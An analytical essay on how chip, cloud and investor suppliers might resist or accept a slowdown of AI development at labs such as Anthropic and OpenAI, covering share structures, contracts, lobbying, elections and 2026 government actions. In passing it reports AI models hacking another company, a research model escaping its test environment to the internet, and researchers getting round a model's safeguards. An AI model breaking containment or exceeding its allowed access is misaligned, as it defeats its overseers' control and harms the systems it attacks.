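Amazon and Google can't vote on whether Anthropic pauses training. They own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), but their Class N shares earn the same profits as ordinary shares and have no vote except where the law requires one. Delaware law can require one if, for example, a company wants to worsen that class's rights.

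Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of TSMC bought $26 billion of new shares when Anthropic went public in November 2026. These were all Class N too. Nvidia and Microsoft may have some voting shares from their earlier investments, but they would still be outvoted. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four.

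Class N shares generally turn into voting shares if their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer, as Anthropic explains in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amazon could therefore sell to an investor who wanted faster progress, but all the voting shares outside the founders' special one carry only 49.9% of the vote. Those shares would matter more if most of the founders couldn't agree on how to vote, because the founders' share would then follow the split among the other voters, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

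Shareholders without votes can still sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and Delaware lets large shareholders sue if they think the directors have failed to do so. Amazon could argue that the directors ignored its interests by choosing a long pause. It would probably lose, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal stake in it.

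### What Microsoft can vote on at OpenAI

Microsoft can vote to remove OpenAI's directors but can't choose their replacements. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's whole board and can replace directors at any time, as OpenAI explains in *Our structure*. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove directors only by a two-thirds vote, and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates who opposed OpenAI's original plan.

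When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, the Foundation 26%, and employees and other investors 47%. To remove directors over the Foundation's opposition, Microsoft would have needed about 84% of the votes held by employees and other investors. It could then have removed two of the seven directors, and the Foundation would have named their successors. Later funding rounds have changed the percentages, but the Foundation still fills the vacancies.

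Microsoft also can't buy seats on the board, because the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI to get the Foundation's written consent before creating new shares that vote on directors. On safety and security, the memorandum requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director who voted to end a safety pause because it was costing Microsoft money would break the company's charter. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model passes OpenAI's usual tests. Microsoft may have other contractual rights that its public summaries of the deal omit.

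These rules protect a slowdown only if the people at the Foundation want one. Almost all of its directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation will receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the Foundation to favor speed over caution. The Foundation may therefore have more power than Microsoft to resist a slowdown, and its own financial reason to do so.

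Microsoft has influenced OpenAI without using votes. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors fired Altman, and Microsoft, which had no board seat, learned of it only shortly before the public did. Within three days Nadella had offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman soon returned as CEO.

That is the best example of a supplier helping to overturn a lab's decision, but it worked because nearly all the staff wanted the same thing as Microsoft. If a lab's leaders and staff agreed to slow down, a supplier could hire only the few who disagreed. Firing OpenAI's chief executive has also become harder and now requires the votes of two-thirds of the directors who aren't employees, according to trial documents described in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026).

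### Holding back the next investment

Suppliers can refuse to invest more. Some of them have already promised money on conditions that a slowdown might break:

| Money still to come | What unlocks it | Would a training pause stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google to Anthropic, $10 billion | conditions that can include revenue targets | only if sales suffer |
| AMD to Anthropic, $2.5 billion | delivery and installation of AMD chips | only if Anthropic also delays the chips |
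| Amazon to Anthropic, part of the $25 billion agreed in April | computing capacity | only if Anthropic takes less capacity |

The amounts for Google and AMD come from Zinner. The conditions on Google's and Amazon's money come from contracts that Rijo (2026) analyzes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to missing one. All three conditions reward growth in sales or computing rather than better models, although better models help Anthropic sell more.

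Anthropic could easily manage for a while without the $12.5 billion still to come from Google and AMD. It had $131 billion on hand in October, Mowshowitz reports, and expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November. Before counting any revenue, the total is about three and a half times the $70.7 billion it has to pay on its contracts in the year to September 2027. The money from Google and AMD is about 5% of that total.

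OpenAI is in a much weaker position because it needs new money every year. The $35 billion conditional part of Amazon's investment would cover about nine months of OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2026.

Nvidia has already shown that it can reconsider an investment. After the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was rethinking its plan to put $100 billion into OpenAI, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said the plan had been "never a commitment", according to Asianet Newsable. The next trading day, Nvidia's shares fell 2.9% and Oracle's 2.8%. Oracle said the news had "zero impact" on its dealings with OpenAI and that it was confident OpenAI could raise the money it needed.

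Nvidia's doubts show how quickly one supplier's threat to OpenAI becomes a problem for the others, though those doubts were unrelated to a slowdown. If Nvidia withheld money to punish OpenAI for pausing, OpenAI would have less money to pay Oracle, and Oracle would probably ask Nvidia to release the funds.

### Chips, customers and rent

A cloud company has usually signed a contract to provide a lab's machines, so it can't simply give them to a rival when the lab pauses. It has more freedom with machines it hasn't promised to anyone. A lab that has stopped training doesn't need many more of these at first, so losing access to them would mostly hurt it when it wants to start again. A lab planning to pause for a year would have to consider that its rivals might have reserved the newest chips by then. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a supplier had disadvantaged the lab on purpose,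 since the supplier could blame a shortage.

SpaceX is the exception, because it can end its deal with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. A quarter's rent under that deal equals more than a third of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX's Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude, which makes SpaceX less likely to punish Anthropic for slowing down, since a pause would help Grok catch up. But SpaceX might well want the chips back while Anthropic was using fewer of them.

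The large cloud companies also bring Anthropic many of its customers. Sales through their online marketplaces made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The cloud company bills the customer, takes a fee and passes on the rest. If Anthropic fell behind during a pause and its models sold poorly, Google could promote Gemini to those customers for ordinary commercial reasons, without trying to punish Anthropic.

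Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash for the chips it leases to Anthropic. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, but those issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%. Rijo explains that the interest is added to the debt every quarter, so a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.09 billion in a year at the lower rate and $1.14 billion at the higher one.

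That is a penalty for breaking the contract, though a small one for a company of Anthropic's size. If a slowdown hurt Anthropic's sales without putting it in breach, the notes would give it more time to pay. Zinner adds that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### Why a supplier might prefer to renegotiate

A supplier could also refuse to reduce a lab's payments, even if the slowdown left the lab short of money. But forcing a very large customer into default can cost the supplier more than giving it a discount.

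Under its contract with Oracle, OpenAI would pay roughly $60 billion a year for machines that cost Oracle about $38 billion a year. If OpenAI slowed down and its sales stalled, it might be able to pay only, say, $45 billion.

- If Oracle accepts $45 billion, it still has $7 billion left after its costs.
- If Oracle demands the full rent, OpenAI defaults, and Oracle can rent out only half the machines at the old price, it collects $30 billion and loses $8 billion.

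If Oracle renegotiates, it is $15 billion a year better off and doesn't have to tell its lenders that nearly half its backlog has disappeared.

This changes if computing is scarce. If Oracle could rent out all the machines for 20% more than OpenAI was paying, it would collect $72 billion and would be glad to have them back. OpenAI's bargaining power depends on whether the other labs slow down too. If they all do, many machines will sit idle and Oracle needs to keep OpenAI as a tenant. If OpenAI slows down alone during a shortage, Oracle can bargain much harder, but it also has much less reason to object to the slowdown.

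A default would also hurt the guarantors. Nvidia had $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments supporting data centers as of July, according to a tally by The Information that Parekh describes. Hoffman (2026) warns in *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* that one failure in this patchwork of loans and insurance can expose several backers to losses. Nvidia would therefore want OpenAI's landlord in Ohio to be lenient. The landlord might refuse, since Nvidia would have to cover much of the unpaid rent.

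Microsoft has already rewritten its agreement with OpenAI twice. In October 2025 it gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier and got the $250 billion purchase commitment (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 it agreed to let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud company and to cap the total share of revenue that OpenAI pays it. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue (Microsoft, 2026).

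OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", so delaying a model wouldn't increase the share of revenue OpenAI owes. Neither renegotiation was about a slowdown, but they show that Microsoft will give up valuable rights to keep a large customer, at least when it gets something in return.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced the first pause on August 18, 2026. It had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*. In July its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and its researchers had since concluded that Astra, then unreleased, was a critical cybersecurity risk. Other training continued, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it made the announcement.

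The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and went further. After a research model reached the internet from a test environment meant to prevent this, OpenAI stopped all training and testing of its most capable models. It also stopped running them with tools, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written digest of a story in The Verge. Work on less capable models could continue.

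No supplier is on record as objecting to either pause, changing an order or asking for new terms, though suppliers could have complained privately. OpenAI kept spending. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI in the September quarter was about two-thirds higher than the quarterly average of the previous fiscal year. That quarter included the first pause and all but the last day of the second. Nvidia gave its Ohio guarantee in August, the month of the first announcement.

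The suppliers' silence is weak evidence that they would accept a longer slowdown. The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, about 1.4% of a five-year contract, and OpenAI still owed its rent during them.

The reason for the pauses also made it awkward for suppliers to object. OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's computers, so a cloud company that publicly urged OpenAI to resume training would have looked reckless, and could have been the next victim. Suppliers might react very differently if a lab paused as a precaution, before anything had gone wrong.

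A much better test would be a lab's request to postpone a large data center because it wanted to slow down. Its suppliers would have to either accept the lost income or hold the lab to its contract.

### Anthropic and Nvidia on chip exports

Anthropic's argument with Nvidia over China is a better test of whether a supplier's money can keep a lab quiet. Anthropic wants the US government to limit sales of advanced chips to China, which would cost Nvidia a lot of business.

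Anthropic and Nvidia were arguing in public before Nvidia invested in Anthropic. On April 30, 2025, Anthropic called for tighter export controls and described smugglers who had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American companies should focus on innovation rather than "tell tall tales". At a conference in Paris that June, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said about AI.

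On November 18, 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Huang said he had long admired Anthropic's work. Three weeks later, President Trump announced he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China.

Amodei objected again in an interview at Davos on January 20, 2026, calling the decision "crazy" and comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Later that month, he also argued against selling chips to China in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

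Nvidia still put some of the money it had promised into Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, about three weeks after the Davos interview. It bought more shares when Anthropic went public in November. Anthropic continued to speak out despite Nvidia's $10 billion.

This shows only that one lab kept making one argument. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so Amodei had a commercial reason to speak as well as a safety one. Anthropic can also run its models on Google's and Amazon's chips, which makes it less afraid of offending Nvidia. OpenAI would risk more by campaigning against Nvidia's sales, because it needs Nvidia's credit rating to rent its campus in Ohio.

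## How suppliers influence governments

Suppliers can do little to make a lab speed up, but they might persuade governments not to slow labs down. Congress did not come close to passing a general limit on AI training in 2025 or 2026, so suppliers didn't have to defeat one. Instead, they fought over state AI laws, chip exports and new data centers. The US government also acted against Anthropic twice in 2026, which tested whether suppliers would defend a customer.

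### Lobbying budgets

Nvidia spent about $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024. In 2025, its own lobbyists reported $4.97 million, according to *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026). CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that a campaign to keep selling chips to China cost nearly $10.5 million, but Pritchard could not trace about $3.7 million of that total to public filings. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run the campaign, partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long been on the board.

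Even $10.5 million is very little for Nvidia, which sold that much every 12 minutes in the October quarter. But lobbying budgets mostly pay for staff and outside firms, and Nvidia's best lobbyist is its chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose lobbying costs it nothing extra. Huang discussed chip exports with President Trump in person in December 2025 and met members of Congress the same day, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*.

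Amazon, Google and Microsoft have lobbied on a large scale for much longer, and each spent roughly $10 million or more on lobbying in 2024. Much of that had nothing to do with AI. US law requires companies to disclose the subjects they lobby on but not how much they spend on each, so outsiders can't tell how much went to AI.

The labs now have sizable lobbying operations of their own. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the government watchdog POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter.

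Anthropic has lobbied for tighter chip export controls, which Nvidia opposes. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, therefore exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO's total combines Anthropic's budget with those of two other companies, which makes the industry look more united than it is.

### Who pays for the campaigns

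Trade associations are the clearest example of suppliers paying for joint action. The Semiconductor Industry Association's members include Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Micron. Nvidia and AMD compete for the same customers, but both would lose sales if the US government barred them from selling to China. The Data Center Coalition also represents companies with shared interests, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and data center owners. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema co-chairs the newer AI Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include both technology and energy companies. A group like that could become the center of joint opposition to a freeze on construction.

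Suppliers gave very little of the election money. Most of it went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates.

| Group | Best-known funders | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | one light national standard instead of state AI laws |
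| Meta's super PACs | Meta | fewer state AI laws |
| Public First | Anthropic | more safety regulation |

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the groups trying to block state AI rules as backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. But OpenAI's Brockman gave his own money, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) says more precisely that the funding came largely from an OpenAI executive or investors in the company. Andreessen Horowitz profits if AI companies become more valuable, but it doesn't sell them computing.

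Nvidia has been forming a political action committee, according to *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC* (Tom's Hardware). This is probably an ordinary corporate PAC, which collects money from employees and can give a candidate no more than $5,000 per election. If 1,000 employees gave $1,000 each, it would have $1 million, far less than the super PACs spent.

Suppliers have good reasons to leave election spending to others. If Leading the Future defeats a state law, Microsoft benefits without having paid, which is the temptation to free-ride that Olson described. The cloud companies also sell to governments run by both parties, so they could lose business by openly taking sides.

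### The 2026 midterms

Crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million on the 2026 elections, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Crypto groups spent $170 million of that, which leaves about $80 million for AI groups.

The AI groups concentrated on the primaries. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on them, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny summarizes. Of this, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written an AI law in the New York legislature. Bores lost in June and said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

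Leading the Future became much more cautious after that. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in the bank. Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) links the change to a backlash from voters in both parties.

In November, the AI industry's super PACs lost their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed were defeated (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). White found that crypto and AI groups won every race in which their candidate was expected to win, but most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. A group can easily claim a high success rate by giving small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway.

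Democrats won control of Congress, so Republican candidates would have struggled with or without AI money. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped the Democrats in key races. The results therefore don't show that AI money hurt the candidates who received it, but they do make that money less intimidating to politicians. A member of Congress who had seen $21.3 million spent on the Bores race might have avoided AI regulation in June, but by November would have had more reason to worry about voters.

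### State AI laws

Suppliers were closer to a united position on state AI laws than on any other issue. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google and Microsoft urged the Senate to keep the ban, according to press reports that June. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued publicly against it, although Amazon and Google each owned a large part of his company. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

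According to 3DTested, Huang made a similar case to members of Congress that December, telling them that differing state rules would hold back AI. Congress again declined to act. Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can discourage states from passing new laws, but it can't repeal existing ones.

The Senate voted almost unanimously against what three of the largest cloud companies wanted, but the president then gave them part of it. The vote fits Smith's finding that business often loses on issues that attract publicity, although Olson's theory suggests the companies should have done better in Congress. Governors and state attorneys general of both parties had objected loudly, and few senators wanted to defend a ban that also covered state rules on child safety.

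The dispute over state AI laws is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a slowdown, because most of these laws deal with matters such as discrimination, deepfakes and disclosure. A company could easily oppose fifty sets of rules and still accept a single national limit on training.

### Chip exports

Amazon and Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, while Nvidia, which supplies them with chips, opposed it. The 2025 proposal would have required chipmakers to meet American demand before exporting advanced AI chips to China and other countries under American arms embargoes.

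Anthropic also supported the act, while Meta and Google took no public position, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* explains that the cloud companies had a commercial motive, because chips were scarce and the act would have given these companies preferential access. They also liked a clause that would have let "trusted entities" export chips without a license, making it easier to equip their foreign data centers, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025).

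Nvidia argued that the GAIN AI Act would distort the world chip market. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that it would cover even older chips that posed no threat to national security. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the act, but the House's did not. In November 2025, White House officials urged Congress to reject the act, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Congress left the act out of the final bill.

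Nvidia won, but it is unclear how much its lobbying mattered. The act might have failed anyway, because the House had no matching provision and the administration wanted American chips to dominate world markets. The victory was also worth less than it seemed, because China was itself restricting imports of Nvidia's chips.

The cloud companies' support for the act shows that they will oppose Nvidia when their interests conflict. They would have less reason to support a law capping the number of chips in the United States, because it would limit their own access to chips along with that of Nvidia's other customers. But if the law exempted companies that already had large data centers, Amazon and Microsoft might support it too.

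Nvidia's influence seems to depend heavily on the executive branch. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Teter had called a senior Commerce Department official in 2025 about Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips into China. *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026) says that after the call, investigators had to send every request to Nvidia through that official. If the report is accurate, this is a good example of quiet politics, because few voters would notice such a change.

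Nvidia's position in Congress is now much worse. Huang, who had returned as chief executive after a brief absence, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. He acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but said Nvidia had followed the rules. Senators of both parties attacked him, and one Republican wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

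In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that America should always get the most advanced chips first. This is close to the stated aim of the act that Nvidia had fought a year earlier. The principle constrains Nvidia much less than a law would, but the change in tone suggests that the company expects tougher rules.

Trump still supported Jensen Huang. Two days before the hearing, he said that "we have to let him get back to business" and played down calls for tighter export controls on Blackwell, the chip generation Nvidia is about to replace, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*.

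### Data-center bans and the superintelligence bill

A freeze on new data centers would harm more suppliers than any other kind of slowdown, so it should face the broadest opposition. Even so, suppliers have often lost local fights over such freezes.

In October 2025, Sinema lobbied for a new data center in Chandler, Arizona. She warned local officials that the federal government would soon take over the decision, and urged them to approve the project while they could still set conditions. The city council rejected it 7–0 in December. In November 2026, voters elsewhere backed local bans.

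Suppliers have had an easier time with state governments. Maine's legislature passed a temporary statewide ban on large data centers in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, objecting that it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. The prospect of jobs in Jay appears to have mattered more than anything the national suppliers did.

The difference between towns and states makes sense financially. A town that rejects a data center avoids the noise and power lines but gives up some tax revenue. Nvidia can usually sell the same chips to a site in another county. Local bans only start to limit AI development when there are so many that builders run out of other good sites. Until then, a national supplier has little reason to spend heavily on fighting any one ban.

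The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would affect every supplier. It would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to regulate the technology. If Congress passed it, Nvidia could still sell chips for running existing models, but labs would have much less reason to order the enormous clusters they use for training.

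Suppliers are not the reason the bill has not become law. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress when its sponsors introduced it, and few Republicans would have supported it even if no company had objected. The next Congress will be a better test of suppliers' influence. Democrats will control the committees from January 2027, and Casar has said his priority will be a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Trump could still veto anything Congress passes.

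A narrower ban would also divide suppliers more. AEP would have no obvious reason to oppose it, since a data center uses electricity whether or not its models are improving themselves. Nvidia would have more reason to worry, because automated research could use many chips.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The first action against Anthropic arose from a 2025 contract, worth up to $200 million, to supply Claude to the US military. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement. Pentagon officials wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

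On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused to change its terms, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a "supply chain risk" and said no military contractor could do any business with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent Anthropic most of its computers, are all military contractors. If officials had enforced Hegseth's words literally, all three would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

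The formal notice that followed was much narrower and mainly covered the use of Claude in military contracts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all said they would keep offering Claude to their other customers. Microsoft also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. A technology trade association whose members include Amazon and Nvidia wrote to Hegseth to express concern. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures against Anthropic, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law.

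This is good evidence that suppliers will defend a lab in public, and even in court. But they were also defending themselves, since Microsoft sells products that use Claude, and all military contractors had reason to fear a rule that let the Pentagon choose their business partners. Anthropic also wasn't trying to slow AI development, so the dispute doesn't show whether the same companies would support a lab that was.

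### The June order against Anthropic's best models

The second action began with Amazon, a supplier that owns about 15% of Anthropic. Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It had said that models of this class were so good at hacking that it would release one to the public only with strong safeguards. Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 and found a way around some of those safeguards.

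Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, gives the fullest account of what happened next:

1. Amazon told Anthropic about the problem.
2. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.
3. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other labs.
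4. On June 12, the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes.
5. The Commerce Department then banned any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a related model.

The ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to separate them from everyone else, so it switched off both models for all customers, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its older models stayed online. The company said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known security flaws that other public models could also find.

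The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The models had been unavailable for just over two weeks. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) attributes the decision to Anthropic's cooperation with officials and a review of the security concerns.

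Amazon's part in this is hard to reconcile with the idea that suppliers protect the labs they supply from the government. Jassy took the matter to a cabinet secretary when he could have left it with Anthropic. He may not have expected such a drastic response, and a company that finds a security flaw has good reason to report it. He was also one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week, according to the Reuters source quoted in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026).

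Amazon was also an investor in OpenAI, which stood to gain customers. Nolan's account doesn't support the idea that this motivated Jassy, since he mentioned other labs' models as well. Amazon also had more to lose than most companies from a hacking tool, because so many businesses keep their data on its servers.

The order cost suppliers very little. Anthropic still owed its minimum payments, and its sales kept growing quickly that summer. A ban on training, or one that lasted a year, might have drawn a much stronger response.

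*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) traces the June restrictions to the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Nolan describes the contract fight as a separate issue that had made officials more hostile to the company. Nolan's account seems more convincing because Amazon's discovery explains why the order came in June.

### Would governments avoid a slowdown anyway?

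A government might decide not to slow AI down even if no supplier lobbied it, because AI investment supports economic growth and share prices. This is Lindblom's structural power, and figures from 2026 give a rough idea of its strength.

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Axios reported that AI construction was one reason the government had revised its estimate upward.

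Economic growth depends on how fast AI investment rises, which makes the effect of a slowdown easy to misjudge. Suppose that without a slowdown, AI investment would grow by half in a year, from its early 2026 level of 1.4% of GDP to 2.1%, and that half of the increase would go to imported chips and equipment. The increase would then add about 0.35 percentage points to American growth.

- If a slowdown held AI investment at its current level, the economy would lose those 0.35 points.
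- If a slowdown cut AI investment in half, output would fall by about 0.35 points, so growth would be about 0.7 points lower than it would have been.

An economy growing at 4.3% would keep growing in both cases, but one growing at 1% would nearly stall in the second. The actual effect would be larger, because construction workers who lost their jobs would also spend less.

Share prices could matter about as much. Suppose households own $50 trillion of shares and prices fall by 10%. A common rule of thumb among economists is that people spend 3 cents less a year for every dollar they lose, so households would cut their spending by $150 billion a year, or about 0.5% of GDP. The S&P 500 fell by slightly more than 10% between early October and November 20, 2026, without any law to slow AI down.

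These are serious costs for a president who faces an election, but governments accept costs this large when they care enough about something else. When markets fell after Trump announced new tariffs in April 2025, he suspended most of the tariffs within days, partly because the bond market had become unstable, but he kept some and later added others.

In the June order, the administration gave Anthropic only 90 minutes, even though the company had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Concern for investors evidently did not keep officials from acting against a leading AI company. But the order stopped two models and no construction, so it put almost no growth at risk. The decision might have been much harder if it had meant stopping work on OpenAI's campus in Ohio.

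Administration officials have also intervened to stabilize a supplier. Mollman and Feldman report that Trump called Huang twice during Huang's absence from Nvidia, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to let Nvidia's board speak to officials who could reassure it about his return. This help may reflect personal loyalty as much as economics, but it is unusual for a company that both parties in Congress were investigating.

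The growth argument would be much weaker if AI investment had already collapsed for other reasons, because a government considering a cap would have little growth left to protect. But that government might also face pressure from ruined lenders and unemployed electricians to restart construction.

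## How suppliers answered the 2026 calls for a slower pace

In the second half of 2026, the heads of the leading labs called for slower AI development. Any supplier that objected would be contradicting its biggest customers. Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected anyway, but most other suppliers appear to have said nothing in public.

### What the labs proposed

On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The number of signers later reached 1,224, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi.

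The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) suggests that they chose cautious wording because of the regulatory climate. Officials had recently forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and OpenAI to delay the full release of another.

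The day after the letter, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the labs were coming to agree a slowdown might be necessary, but that none could risk going first.

In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". On September 12 Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control. The second is that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's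 computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab lets outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

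Amodei wanted labs to take enough time to make each model safe, not to stop training models. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

The second step is the one that could cost suppliers money, and the labs can't easily take it by themselves. Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, even if their motive is safety. A supplier could therefore prevent an agreed limit by persuading the government not to help, without having to persuade any lab to keep racing.

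### Who answered

| Supplier | Public answer to Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Huang opposed it and wanted AI developed "as fast as we can" |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" but not control by a few firms |
| Google | Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported it |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk agreed with it |
| Amazon, Oracle, AMD and CoreWeave | no known position |
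| Power companies and large lenders | no known position |

Musk responded within hours. Altman followed the same day, writing "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and promising to admit outside evaluators too (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

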